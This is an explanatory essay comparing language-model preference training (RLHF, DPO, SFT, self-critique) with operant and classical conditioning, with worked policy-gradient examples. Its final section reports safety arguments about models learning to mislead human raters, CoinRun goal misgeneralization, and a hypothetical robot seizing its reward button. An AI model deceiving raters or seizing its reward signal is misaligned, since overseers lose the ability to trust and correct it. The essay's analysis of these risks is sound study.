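# Which preference-training methods resemble operant reinforcement and which do not

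## Operant and classical conditioning, and how a language model is trained

Conditioning is learning in which experience changes how an animal behaves in a given situation, and psychologists divide it into two kinds. In operant conditioning, the learner's own actions become more or less frequent because of their consequences. For example, a rat that gets food when it presses a lever will press the lever more. In classical conditioning, one stimulus comes to predict another regardless of what the learner does. For example, a dog that hears a metronome before its meals starts to salivate at the sound. The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov worked out classical conditioning in the early twentieth century. The American psychologists Edward Thorndike and B. F. Skinner contributed most to the study of operant conditioning.

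Writers on AI have borrowed the vocabulary of conditioning for language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The Harvard Gazette's *Pivotal role of reinforcement learning in modern large language models*, for example, connects Skinner's experiments on caged rats to the methods that train today's models. The comparison has some merit, but developers train models toward preferred behavior in several ways, which differ in who writes the response, what its consequence does, and what changes inside the model. Calling them all conditioning explains little unless we know what an animal has to do, and what has to happen to it, for each kind of conditioning to take place.

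### The rat and the lever

*A hypothalamic-thalamostriatal circuit that controls approach-avoidance conflict in rats* describes a typical operant procedure. The rats already knew how to press a lever for sugar. In each trial, a tone and a light came on for 30 seconds, and each press during that time dropped a sucrose pellet into a dish. After about three days of 24 trials each, the rats pressed significantly more while the tone and light were on than in the 30 seconds before.

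The procedure has three parts: a cue (the tone and light), a response (the press) and a consequence (the pellet). Nobody moves the rat's paw. In his 1938 book *The Behavior of Organisms* (B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2016), Skinner called such behavior "emitted", as opposed to "elicited". A cinder in the eye elicits a blink, but nothing in the cage forces a press in that way, so Skinner measured how often the rat pressed. The rate rose when food followed and fell when food stopped. The animal has to produce the response at least once before anything can reinforce it, so the strength of an operant response cannot start from zero.

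An "emitted" response can still follow a cue. Skinner allowed that a cue can set the occasion on which a response will be reinforced. Lewon and Domjan (2026), in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, go further and argue that once the cue is part of the definition, the idea of spontaneous behavior must be dropped. So the fact that a chatbot writes only when prompted does not rule out calling its writing operant. The rat in this experiment also has a cue, and its pressing is still operant.

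The principle behind the procedure is older than Skinner. Thorndike shut cats in boxes that opened when the cat worked a latch, and the cats got better at escaping. This work led him to the law of effect, the rule that responses followed by good outcomes become more likely in that situation. The full law, stated in *Animal Intelligence* (Thorndike, 1911), adds that bad outcomes make a response less likely and that greater satisfaction or discomfort produces a greater change. Thorndike defined satisfaction by the animal's behavior rather than its feelings. A satisfying state of affairs is one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often works to keep.

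Thorndike also proposed the law of exercise, under which an animal's response becomes more firmly tied to a situation through repetition, without any reward. Some model training looks more like this kind of practice than like reward.

### Pavlov's dog

Pavlov's *Conditioned Reflexes* (1927) describes a dog whose salivary duct a surgeon has rerouted to the outside of the cheek so that an observer can count the drops. The gland is idle without a special stimulus. When a metronome starts, saliva begins to flow after 9 seconds, and eleven drops collect in 45 seconds. The dog also turns toward the place where food usually appears and licks its lips. Food placed in the mouth triggers salivation within 1 to 2 seconds, without any learning.

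In the usual terms, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought*, food is the unconditioned stimulus and salivation to it is the unconditioned response. After repeated pairing with food, a sound becomes the conditioned stimulus, and salivation to the sound alone is the conditioned response. Pavlov thought of the sound as a signal. The sight of food is also such a signal. Puppies that had lived on milk alone did not salivate when shown bread or meat until they had eaten it several times.

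### Why contingency draws the line

The experiments that Lewon and Domjan review make it hard to separate operant from classical conditioning by the type of behavior involved, though Skinner leaned toward treating glandular responses as classical and purposeful movement as operant. In one experiment, a key lit up and then grain arrived, whether or not the pigeon did anything, and 68 of the 70 pigeons pecked the key at some point in 160 trials. Rats similarly lick and gnaw a lever that slides into the cage just before food comes, though they need not touch it to be fed. Pecking and lever pressing are the textbook operant responses, but both can arise through classical conditioning.

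Contingency distinguishes operant from classical conditioning. A consequence is contingent on a response if it would not have come without the response. Experimenters can test for this with the omission procedure, which reverses the dependence by cancelling the food on any trial in which the animal makes the conditioned response. If food were reinforcing the response, the response should never become established. Yet one dog, Vicki, kept salivating through 800 such trials. Ten pigeons trained from the start with pecking cancelling the grain all learned to peck anyway, and nine of them kept pecking. These animals were responding to what the light or sound predicted, and the effect of their own behavior had little influence.

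Skinner (1935) made the same distinction in *Two Types of Conditioned Reflex and a Pseudo Type*, based on what the response does. Salivating prepares a dog for food that is already coming, whereas pressing a lever produces the food.

Contingency also has a simple arithmetic. Eelen (2018), in *Classical Conditioning*, writes the classical case as two probabilities: the chance of food given the sound, and the chance of food without the sound. If the first is higher, the sound comes to signal food; if the two are equal, the sound gains no special meaning. The experimenter controls both stimuli, so nothing that the dog does enters either number. (Rescorla and Wagner later built a learning rule on a related idea, that an outcome teaches only so far as it is unexpected.)

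In the operant case, the response takes the place of the sound, so the contingency is the probability of reward with a response minus the probability without one. *A Closer Look at the Effects of Repeated Cocaine Exposure* gives an example. The experimenters divided each session into one-second periods, and a rat's first press in any period had a 1-in-20 chance of earning a pellet. They then added free pellets, with the same 1-in-20 chance, in every second when the rat did not press. Presses still sometimes came just before pellets, but the contingency was now 0.05 − 0.05 = 0, because the rat was equally likely to get a pellet whether or not it pressed.

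Some definitions of contingency are looser. Donahoe (2014), in *Evocation of Behavioral Change by the Reinforcer is the Critical Event*, recalls that for Skinner in 1948, a reinforcer might count as contingent merely because it followed the response, and that animals fed at arbitrary moments repeated whatever they had just been doing. The stricter definition is more useful for language models. Policy-gradient training, the kind writers most often compare with Skinner's operant conditioning, subtracts a baseline from each reward, so the update depends on how much better a response did than the model's usual result.

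Donahoe argues that operant and classical conditioning differ in how the experimenter arranges events, not in the learning mechanism. In both Pavlov's and Skinner's procedures, when food arrives, some stimulus is always present and the animal has always just done something. Nothing available to the learning mechanism at that instant distinguishes the two procedures. Their effects diverge only over many trials, because the experimenter holds the stimulus constant in Pavlov's procedure and the response constant in Skinner's.

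The two arrangements also overlap. When a light signals that a press will bring a pellet, the light and the pellet occur together, which adds a Pavlovian pairing to the operant one. The two usually work together, but *Motivational Mechanisms and Outcome Expectancies Underlying the Approach Bias toward Addictive Substances* describes a case in which they conflict. A food bowl retreated from hungry chicks at twice the speed of their approach and came toward them at twice their speed when they ran away, so the chicks had to learn to overcome their pull toward the food to get any. A training method might likewise resemble operant conditioning in one respect and classical conditioning in another, so a single label could easily mislead.

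### How a language model learns

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. A program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole response is therefore a product, which Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, write out along these lines:

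P(response | prompt) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × …

A reply of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.36, their product. The product of hundreds of such numbers is tiny, so researchers add their logarithms instead. A model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt is called a policy, a term from reinforcement learning. The term suggests a comparison with animals, in which the text so far is the situation and the next token is the act.

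The model's weights are the numbers that determine these probabilities, and a large model has billions of them. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust the weights so that, at each position, the token that actually came next becomes more probable. The usual measure of error, the loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. The loss is about 1.61 if that probability was 0.2 and about 0.11 if it was 0.9.

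The gradient shows which of a language model's several billion weights to raise and which to lower. It is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry shows how much the loss would change if that weight rose very slightly. Training moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then repeats this on more text. Backpropagation computes the gradient by starting at the output, where the error is known, and working back through the layers, using the chain rule of calculus to find how much each connection contributed. One backward pass gives every entry, whereas nudging the weights one at a time would take billions of separate runs.

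A pretrained model can already produce many different replies to most prompts, some good and some terrible. Skinner described operant conditioning as selection from a large repertory of things the animal already does. A language model gets its repertory from pretraining, and developers then use one or more of four methods to shift it.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of supplied example responses, token by token. It uses the same training method as pretraining, on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts.

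In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a network, called the reward model, on human or AI comparisons of responses. The language model then writes its own responses, and the reward model scores each one. A policy-gradient update makes high-scoring responses more probable, while a penalty discourages the language model from moving far from the reference model, a frozen copy of its starting point.

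Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, and makes the preferred one more probable relative to the other. It needs no separate reward model and no sampling step.

In constitution-based self-critique, the model uses a set of written principles to critique and rewrite its own responses, or to compare them. The rewritten responses can then serve as fine-tuning examples, and the comparisons can train a reward model.

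All four methods use backpropagation, which works the same way wherever the text came from. They differ in which responses they train on and which quantity they take the gradient of. Zhao and colleagues classify the methods by the source of the responses. Training is on-policy if the responses are fresh samples from the current model, and off-policy otherwise. SFT and the common form of preference optimization are therefore off-policy. RLHF is on-policy, and so is reinforcement learning from a constitution, provided that it trains on fresh samples. Zhao and colleagues treat these labels as descriptions of the dominant case, not as fixed.

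### Four questions

The animal experiments suggest what to ask of each method:

1. Did the learner emit the trained response?
2. Does a consequence depend on that response?
3. How does the learning process assign credit?
4. What changes inside the learner?

The rat emits the lever press and the pellet depends on it, whereas a stimulus elicits the dog's saliva and the food comes whether or not the dog salivates.

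Credit assignment means working out which earlier actions, and which internal connections, should change because of an outcome. Animals rely heavily on timing. Thorndike imagined four boxes in which turning a button opened the door after one, five, fifty or five hundred seconds. A cat would learn to escape promptly from the first box soonest, and would almost certainly never learn to do so from the last. An electric shock teaches an animal to avoid a wrong path if it comes just as the animal takes that path, but does almost nothing if it comes ten or twenty seconds later. Attention also matters. A cat that happens to push the button with its nose while clawing at a gap learns less than one that is attending to its nose. A language model may write hundreds of tokens before it receives a single score, so credit assignment is at least as pressing a problem for its developers.

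Thorndike guessed that learning alters the connections between nerve cells, but acknowledged that no one knew the nature of the alteration. Lewon and Domjan distinguish two links that an animal might store. One is from situation to response, as the law of effect describes, and the other is from situation to outcome, as in Pavlovian conditioning. Researchers can read every weight in a language model before and after training, which is a great advantage over studying an animal, but this does not settle what the model has learned. A changed weight might belong to one narrow habit or to a representation, a pattern of internal activity that stands for something and that many behaviors can draw on.

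### One prompt, three responses

The methods are easiest to compare on an example small enough to work by hand. Suppose a user asks a factual question and the model can give only three responses. A is wrong, B is right but curt, and C is right and explains why.

| Response | Probability | Log-probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | −0.357 | 0 |
| B | 0.25 | −1.386 | 1 |
| C | 0.05 | −2.996 | 2 |

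In this simplified example, training can adjust only the three log-probabilities. They serve as logits, raw scores that a fixed formula turns into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all three. At the start that sum is 1, so the formula returns 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. The probabilities still add up to 1 after any change to the scores, so one response can gain probability only if another loses it. Adding the same amount to all three scores leaves the probabilities unchanged.

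The average reward is 0.70 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.35, out of a possible 2. The model usually gives the worst answer and gives the best one, C, about once in twenty samples. There is a 60 percent chance that C does not appear in ten samples, so Skinner's point about responses an animal has yet to produce applies directly to C.

A real model can't adjust the probability of each response separately. It uses the same weights for every prompt, so training it toward C on this question also shifts its answers to others. The three-response example can show which way and how strongly each method pushes the probabilities, but not how credit spreads across billions of shared weights. Evidence on that has to come from real networks.

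## The view that RLHF is operant conditioning

Of the four training methods, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) fits Skinner's terms best. The model writes a response, a reward model scores it, and training makes similar responses more or less common depending on the score. People who call this operant conditioning usually argue from history, but the mathematics is a better argument. The rule that updates a language model in RLHF closely resembles one psychologists use to describe how animals shift between two rewarded options.

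### From the puzzle box to the chatbot

In 1951 Marvin Minsky designed SNARC (the Stochastic Neural Analog Reinforcement Calculator), a network of artificial neurons that learned to solve a maze by trial and error, much as Thorndike's cats had learned to open their boxes. According to a University of Houston series on the history of machines, it barely worked. When the reward comes at the end of a maze, it is hard to tell which turns led to it.

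Psychology also supplied much of the field's vocabulary. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, traces the term "reward" to operant conditioning and the law of effect, and says "reinforcement" entered machine learning in the 1960s. In an explainer for the Harvard Gazette, Harvard's Kempner Institute describes an "important thread" from Skinner's work to today's AI. Crair (2025), in *Why we should thank pigeons for our AI breakthroughs*, calls the reinforcement learning behind the most advanced systems "far more pigeon than human".

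But Lambert also traces much of the mathematics to optimal control, which engineers developed to steer physical systems without drawing on animal experiments. The vocabulary that RLHF shares with operant conditioning doesn't show that the two procedures match.

The view that RLHF is operant conditioning would be more persuasive if what animal trainers know carried over to models. A neuroscientist who has trained rats and mice for 20 years has listed lessons that might. Newly weaned rats learn arbitrary discriminations faster and more reliably than adults, so developers might start RLHF as soon as a model shows recognizably good or bad behavior, without waiting for pretraining to finish. A dog that learns "sit" at a class in the park may not sit at home, because it cannot tell whether the word, the park or the cookie was the cue. Developers might therefore vary the irrelevant features of their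 training prompts. The neuroscientist offers these as proposals to test.

One lesson on the list, about extinction, did not carry over to models. Extinction is the fading of a learned behavior when reinforcement stops, as when a puppy trained not to jump on people starts again because nobody at home enforces the rule. The neuroscientist first assumed that models keep learning from users after release, and corrected the list on hearing that developers generally freeze the weights. A model with frozen weights keeps its trained behavior until someone trains it again.

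According to *A primer on operant conditioning*, such training works when the cue is a reliable predictor, the animal prefers the outcome, and the animal connects the outcome with its own action. In RLHF, the prompt can serve as the cue. The other two conditions are harder to apply to a model, and some critics deny that a model receives its reward at all. The training procedure itself matches operant conditioning more closely.

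### How RLHF works

OpenAI's InstructGPT set the pattern for RLHF, and ChatGPT followed its method. According to Lambert, InstructGPT's developers fine-tuned a model on roughly 10,000 examples of instructions and answers, trained a reward model on comparisons of answers to about 33,000 prompts, and then ran reinforcement learning on about 31,000 prompts.

**The reward model.** Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual way to turn such choices into scores, the Bradley-Terry model. If two responses have rewards r₁ and r₂, then

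P(annotator prefers response 1) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

In the three-response example, where A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, annotators would prefer C to B about 73 percent of the time and C to A about 88 percent of the time. Developers train the reward model, itself a language model, to assign the highest possible probability to the annotators' actual choices. Only the difference between rewards matters, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out, so annotators don't need to agree on an absolute scale.

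In the sampling step, the language model writes its own responses to a new set of prompts. Lambert explains that RLHF usually treats a whole response as one action with one reward. The next prompt comes from the dataset and doesn't depend on what the model just wrote. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine. Like the rat's 30-second trials, each round has a cue, a response and a consequence, and then the next one begins.

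**The update.** The rule at the core of RLHF comes from Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*. Williams's learners were small networks whose units fire at random with adjustable probabilities. After each trial, every weight changes by

learning rate × (reward − baseline) × eligibility

A weight's eligibility is the derivative of the log-probability of the learner's last action with respect to that weight. It is positive if slightly increasing the weight would have made the action more likely. Williams named the family of learning rules that use eligibilities REINFORCE, an acronym of their update formula.

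A short piece of algebra shows why the rule works. The average reward is the sum, over all possible responses, of P(response) × reward. Changing the weights changes only the probabilities in that sum, and the derivative of P equals P times the derivative of log P. The slope of the average reward is therefore the average of reward × eligibility over responses sampled from the model. Williams proved that, to a first approximation, the expected update never lowers the average reward, provided that the baseline doesn't depend on the response just given. The rule uses the reward only as a number, so learning doesn't require knowing why one response scored higher than another, just as a rat can learn to press a lever without knowing how the pellet dispenser works.

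When training adjusts only the three scores, the eligibility is 1 − P for the sampled response and −P for each of the others. With the average reward of 0.35 as the baseline and a learning rate of 1, each possible sample has these effects:

| Sampled response | How often | Change in A's score | Change in B's score | Change in C's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | −0.105 | +0.0875 | +0.0175 |
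| B | 0.25 | −0.455 | +0.4875 | −0.0325 |
| C | 0.05 | −1.155 | −0.4125 | +1.5675 |
| Average | | −0.245 | +0.1625 | +0.0825 |

One sample of C raises C's score more than three times as much as one sample of B raises B's. That fits Thorndike's claim that greater satisfaction produces a greater change. But the model gives B five times as often, so on average training raises B's score about twice as much as that of C, the better answer. One step with these average changes moves the probabilities from 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 to about 0.61, 0.33 and 0.06.

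Subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves the average row of the table unchanged but makes learning much less noisy. If the reward model added 100 to every score, the preferences it predicts would not change. But with a baseline of zero, a single sample of the wrong answer, A, would raise A's score by 30, and only the average over many samples would show that A is the worst choice. Haith, whose work on human practice comes up below, notes that dopamine neurons seem to compute a similar difference between received and expected reward.

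The average update also contains the contingency that separates operant from classical conditioning. For any response, the expected change in its score equals

P × (1 − P) × (its reward − the average reward of the other responses)

B's reward is 1, and the other responses average about 0.13, so B's contingency is 0.87. Multiplying by 0.25 × 0.75 gives the 0.1625 in the table. If every response earned the same score, the contingency and the expected change would both be zero, just as free pellets made a rat's pressing pointless in the experiment with one-second periods. The strongest point in favor of the operant view is that, in expectation, policy-gradient training responds to the strict form of contingency, and a reward that merely follows a response, without depending on it, has no net effect.

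### The penalty for leaving the reference model

A reward model is only an imperfect stand-in for human judgment, and a language model that chases its scores too hard can end up with high-scoring nonsense. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model. The quantity to maximize becomes

average reward − β × average of log(P / P_ref)

where P is the response's current probability, P_ref is its probability under the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second average is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another.

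At the best trade-off, shifting a sliver of probability from one response to another gains nothing. That requires reward − β log(P / P_ref) to be the same for every response, and solving for P gives

P = P_ref × e^(reward / β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. With β = 1, the three responses have weights of 0.70 × 1, 0.25 × 2.718 and 0.05 × 7.389, or about 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37. Dividing by their sum gives about 0.40 for A, 0.39 for B and 0.21 for C. Even a perfectly optimized model would still give the wrong answer two times in five. A model that always gave C would have an average reward of 2 and a penalty of about 3.0, for a total of −1.0, which is worse than the 0.35 of the untrained model. A weaker penalty gives reward more influence: with β = 0.5, C's share at the optimum rises to 52 percent.

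Operant procedures have no obvious counterpart to the penalty for departing from the model's starting behavior, and critics might count this against the analogy. But if every response began to earn the same reward while the penalty stayed in place, training would pull the model back toward that behavior, much as lever pressing fades when food pellets stop. Developers can also omit the penalty. Lambert reports that it is turned off entirely in many training runs for reasoning models, where automatic checks of whether an answer is correct replace the reward model.

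### What PPO and GRPO add

Generating responses takes a lot of computation, so developers often take several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the model differs from the one that wrote the responses. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a refinement of REINFORCE, corrects for this by weighting each response by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. To limit how much each batch changes the model, PPO stops counting a well-rewarded response once it has become more likely by more than a set margin, and a poorly rewarded one once it has become less likely by more than that margin. The single step in the example raised B's probability by 31 percent and C's by 21 percent, so with a margin of 20 percent, neither would count in further steps on that batch. PPO also trains a second network to predict the eventual reward from each point in a response, and uses the prediction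 as the baseline.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, drops the second network. The model writes several responses to the same prompt, and GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Whether training makes a response more likely therefore depends on what else the model produces. For example, suppose answer B earns more reward than answer A, and answer C earns more than B. In a group of three A's and one B, the B gets an advantage of +1.73, and training makes it more likely. In a later group of three B's and one C, each B gets −0.58, and training makes the same answer less likely.

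Both additions keep the basic structure of operant conditioning, since the model still emits the response and the consequence still depends on that response. Both also use the same basic update, which Lambert calls the core that the policy-gradient algorithms share.

### The same dynamics in animals

Thorndike's law doesn't specify how much more likely a rewarded act becomes. In 1961 the psychologist Richard Herrnstein proposed a quantitative version, the matching law, which states that an animal choosing repeatedly between options chooses each one in proportion to the total reward it has obtained there. A pigeon that gets two-thirds of its food from the left key makes two-thirds of its pecks on that key, so the average reward per peck is the same on both keys. Experimenters often see matching when food becomes available at random intervals. A neglected key is then likely to have food waiting,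 so the bird gets more food per peck there and returns to it.

Herrnstein and a colleague later explained matching by a process they called melioration, in which an animal drifts toward whichever option currently pays more per choice, and stops when the payoffs are equal. One way to write this down is the replicator equation, which biologists and economists also use in evolutionary game theory:

rate of change of p₁ = η × p₁ × (R₁ − R̄)

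Here p₁ is the probability of choosing option 1, R₁ is the average reward from choosing it, R̄ is the average reward over all choices, and η is a positive learning rate.

Loewenstein (2010), in *Synaptic theory of Replicator-like melioration*, asked what would have to happen in a brain for an animal to behave this way. He considered synapses that change in proportion to reward multiplied by the amount by which neural activity exceeds its average. On average, these changes are proportional to the covariance of reward and activity. He treated the probability of each choice as a function of all the synapses and used the chain rule to find how it would change. Because reward depends on neural activity only through the choice, the covariance splits into a part for each option, which leads to the replicator equation. If the task has two options and learning is slow, the result holds for any network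 that makes the choice, and the details of the network affect only η.

Loewenstein checked the approximation by simulating a task in which one option gave a reward 75 percent of the time and the other 25 percent. Over 1,000 runs, the simulated choices followed the equation.

A policy gradient with two options has the same form. Suppose the learner adjusts only the log-odds of option 1, log(p₁/p₂). The expected REINFORCE update to the log-odds is α × p₁p₂ × (R₁ − R₂), where α is the learning rate. A small change in the log-odds changes p₁ by p₁p₂ times as much. Since R₁ − R̄ equals p₂ × (R₁ − R₂), the result is the replicator equation with η = α × p₁p₂. This makes η about five times higher when the options are equally likely than when one has a probability of 95 percent. Several of Loewenstein's model networks similarly have learning rates roughly proportional to a power of p₁p₂.

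The match is exact in one case. Williams showed that if the learning rate of his simplest unit varies to cancel this dependence, REINFORCE becomes a rule called linear reward-inaction. Loewenstein's first network also follows this rule, which economists had already proposed as a description of how people learn.

The result is impressive, but its generality weakens it as evidence about brains. If almost any network with covariance-driven synapses produces replicator dynamics, then seeing those dynamics in an animal tells us little about its wiring. Loewenstein also hypothesized the synapses rather than measuring them.

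Seung (2004), in *Matching and maximizing are two ends of a spectrum*, showed that a REINFORCE learner that credits each reward only to its latest choice settles into matching, while one that spreads credit over a long run of past choices approaches the highest possible reward. Loewenstein and Seung (2006), in *Operant matching is a generic outcome of synaptic plasticity*, proved a parallel result for synapses. Matching and maximizing can differ when past choices affect present rewards, as they do when food accumulates on a neglected key. In standard RLHF, the prompt does not depend on the model's earlier responses, so crediting only the latest choice does not reduce the reward the model can reach.

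The penalty makes the resemblance closer. Developers often apply it by subtracting β log(P / P_ref) from each response's reward, so the net return falls as a response becomes more common than in the reference model. At the penalized optimum in the example, A, B and C all have a net return of 0.56. The matching law also requires equal returns across every chosen option, though here the returns fall because of a formula rather than an interval schedule, as they do for a pigeon.

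### When the best response loses ground

The two-option result does not extend to three options. Under the replicator equation, the percentage growth rate of a response's probability is proportional to how far its reward exceeds the average, so C would grow by a larger percentage than B from the start. With η = 1 and fixed rewards, the probabilities would reach the penalized optimum of 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21 after one unit of time. The policy gradient multiplies each response's update by its probability once more, so it favors responses that are already common.

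This can even lower C's probability. Suppose A has a probability of 0.39, B has 0.60 and C has 0.01, with the same rewards. One update with a learning rate of 1 raises the average reward from 0.62 to 0.72, but C's probability falls from 0.01 to 0.0095. C's score goes up, but B's goes up far more, and the three probabilities must add up to 1.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, call the extreme form of this "coverage collapse". They constructed a case in which the starting model gives a best response at least about one time in six, and proved that REINFORCE can make that response exponentially rare while the average reward keeps rising. Learning then stalls for an exponentially long time. The proof uses exact gradients, so the collapse doesn't depend on unlucky sampling. The penalty doesn't prevent it either, because a penalty weak enough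 to allow much improvement starts to pull the policy back only after the best response has become rare. Their remedy is to repeatedly reset the reference model to the latest version of the policy.

Their proof concerns a constructed case, though they expect the same problem in real training. It shows that "reward makes good behavior more likely" is too simple a summary of RLHF. A response can earn the highest reward every time it appears and still become rarer, because a more common response is also earning reward. This doesn't count against the operant view, since Skinner also held that a response has to occur before anything can reinforce it.

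### Practice in people

Researchers also make the comparison in reverse, using policy gradients to model living learners. In the eLife preprint *Policy-Gradient Reinforcement Learning as a General Theory of Practice-Based Motor Skill Learning*, Haith (2026) applied REINFORCE to three tasks that people take hundreds or thousands of attempts to learn, using a running average of recent rewards as the baseline.

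In the first task, players of a virtual skittles game swung a ball around a post to hit a target. The model chose a launch angle and speed at random from a bell-shaped distribution, and the rule adjusted its center and spread after each throw. Both people and the model first moved their average throw toward a better region, then slowly became less variable. In the second task, participants steered a cursor with both hands through an unfamiliar mapping. A model that started from random settings needed about 1,000 trials to perform as well as people did at the start. When Haith started it from each participant's own early attempts, its progress closely followed theirs. In the third task, people used wrist movements to guide a cursor through a narrow arc, and the model's success rate rose at a similar pace over about 1,000 trials.

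The second result is the most relevant to language models. Haith attributes the head start to people's understanding of how the task works, and pretraining gives a language model a head start too. In both cases the policy gradient refines behavior that it did not create.

The match with human learning has limits. Haith chose the learning rates to make the simulations match the speed of human learning, so only the shape of the curves counts as evidence. He also had to assume what counted as reward, such as how close the ball came to the skittle. And when people are told only whether they succeeded or failed, they become more variable after errors, which the basic rule does not predict. The eLife assessment called the evidence convincing but concluded that the paper falls short of a general theory, because it does not make clear when the framework offers insights or predictions that other frameworks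 lack.

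## The view that reward alters the model but is never received by it

When a rat presses a lever for a food pellet, it eats the pellet. In RLHF, the score goes to the program that adjusts the model's weights and is not shown to the model. Some AI safety researchers conclude that reward in machine learning is quite unlike a pellet, and that it is a mistake to say a model "gets" reward at all.

### A hundred dogs and no biscuits

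Sam Ringer makes this argument in *Models Don’t “Get Reward”* (2022). In the usual explanation of reinforcement learning, a trainer says "sit" and gives a dog a biscuit if it sits, and the dog learns to sit because it likes biscuits. Ringer thinks this misdescribes policy-gradient training, because the model starts each episode with no record of earlier ones and never observes a result. Ringer instead compares training to a breeder who asks 100 dogs to sit, breeds the ones that do and kills the others. Eventually the breeder has a dog that sits on command, but "No dog ever gets given a biscuit."

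In Ringer's account, a model trained with RLHF can deceive its human raters without seeking reward, the motive people commonly fear. If raters approve of a misleading answer because they don't realize it is misleading, training makes such answers more common, even if nothing inside the model represents the raters or the reward. Training might still produce a model that pursues a goal, but only if it happens to favor such models, and the goal need not be reward.

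Ringer's main example is CoinRun, a video game in which researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent kept running to the right. Both "go to the coin" and "go right" had earned full reward in training, so reward could not favor one over the other. This ambiguity is a real problem, but it doesn't show that biscuits are the wrong analogy for reward. If a trainer gives a dog a biscuit whenever it paws the correct answer to a sum, and the answer is always 6, the dog will learn to paw the 6 rather than to add, even though it eats the biscuits.

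### Where the breeding analogy breaks down

One reply to Ringer is that a dog's biscuit doesn't reach its brain either. The dog's nose and tongue send signals to its brain, which releases chemicals that alter the connections between its neurons. On this view, the biscuit and the score play the same role, since each sets off a process that changes the learner.

This is a good point about how learning works, but it omits that a dog can also taste the biscuit, remember it and watch the hand that held it, so information about the outcome reaches the parts of the brain that make later choices. In RLHF, the score leaves only a change in the weights, though that change might still amount to a kind of memory. A model can name the capital of France only because training changed its weights, and most people would say that it knows the answer. Only experiments can show whether a trained model likewise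 knows which responses score well or simply produces them more often.

Another reply is that gradient descent differs from breeding. It changes a single network and computes an adjustment for every weight, whereas a breeder works with a population and does not need to know how a dog's brain produces sitting. A closer analogy would be a surgeon who adjusts one dog's brain after every trial and erases its memory of that trial.

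"Selection" is still a fair word if it applies to responses instead of models, since responses compete for a fixed amount of probability. But Skinner saw operant conditioning as selection too, so selection in this sense doesn't distinguish training a model from conditioning a rat. Ringer mainly objects to the idea of incentive, that the learner acts in order to get the reward. Thorndike's law of effect never required this, since a cat could learn to escape its box without expecting anything when it works the latch.

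### Three meanings of "reward"

Much of the dispute comes from using one word for an event, a multiplier and a goal.

A pellet is an event. The rat sees it, smells it and eats it.

In Williams's REINFORCE rule, reward is a multiplier on an update. When the model in the three-response example samples C, the reward of 2 exceeds the baseline by 1.65, and C's score rises by 1 × 1.65 × 0.95 = 1.5675. If the developers had doubled every reward and halved the learning rate, the rise would have been 0.5 × 3.30 × 0.95, which is also 1.5675. Doubling a rat's food makes a difference to the rat, but here the weights come out identical, so nothing in the model could register the doubling.

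Reward is a goal when the learner chooses actions in order to get it, like a gambler who moves to whichever slot machine pays best.

Reinforcement learning textbooks usually treat reward as both the number that scales an agent's updates and the agent's goal. In *Evidentialism about Reward*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx (2026) argues that these roles are separate in people and animals. A signal from the retina updates our estimate of how far away an object is, but the signal is not the distance. Similarly, a reward signal may give the mind evidence about how valuable something is, while the mind pursues the value. Someone who could flood their brain with reward signals by pressing a button might then dismiss those signals as misleading, much as we discount an optical illusion once we know its source. This is a philosophical proposal rather than an experimental result, but it suggests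 that people and animals, like machines, can be trained by reward without wanting it.

### Does reward become the goal?

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner made the best-known case for distinguishing the multiplier from the goal in a 2022 essay arguing that reward is "not the optimization target". Turner claims that reward strengthens the computations that led to it. Suppose a developer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. When the robot earns a reward, its network is processing trash, cans and arm movements, so the updates strengthen those computations. The button played no part in the robot's decisions, so the updates don't strengthen any computations about it. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has little reason to seize the button, because doing so would train it to stop caring about trash. Turner makes the same point about people, who can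 know that a drug would be intensely rewarding and still avoid it because of things they already value.

Turner calls a system a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably chooses reward without doing the task over doing the task without reward. A model that merely earns a lot of reward doesn't qualify.

Critics reply that the argument fits only a narrow class of algorithms. Turner's essay was about methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust a policy directly. Other systems use reward, or an estimate of it, when they choose. AlphaZero, for example, compares moves by how likely they are to lead to a win. A chatbot system also uses reward this way if its developers generate several responses to each prompt and return the one that the reward model scores highest. But RLHF usually relies on policy gradients, so the more relevant question is whether a policy gradient can produce a learner that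 pursues reward.

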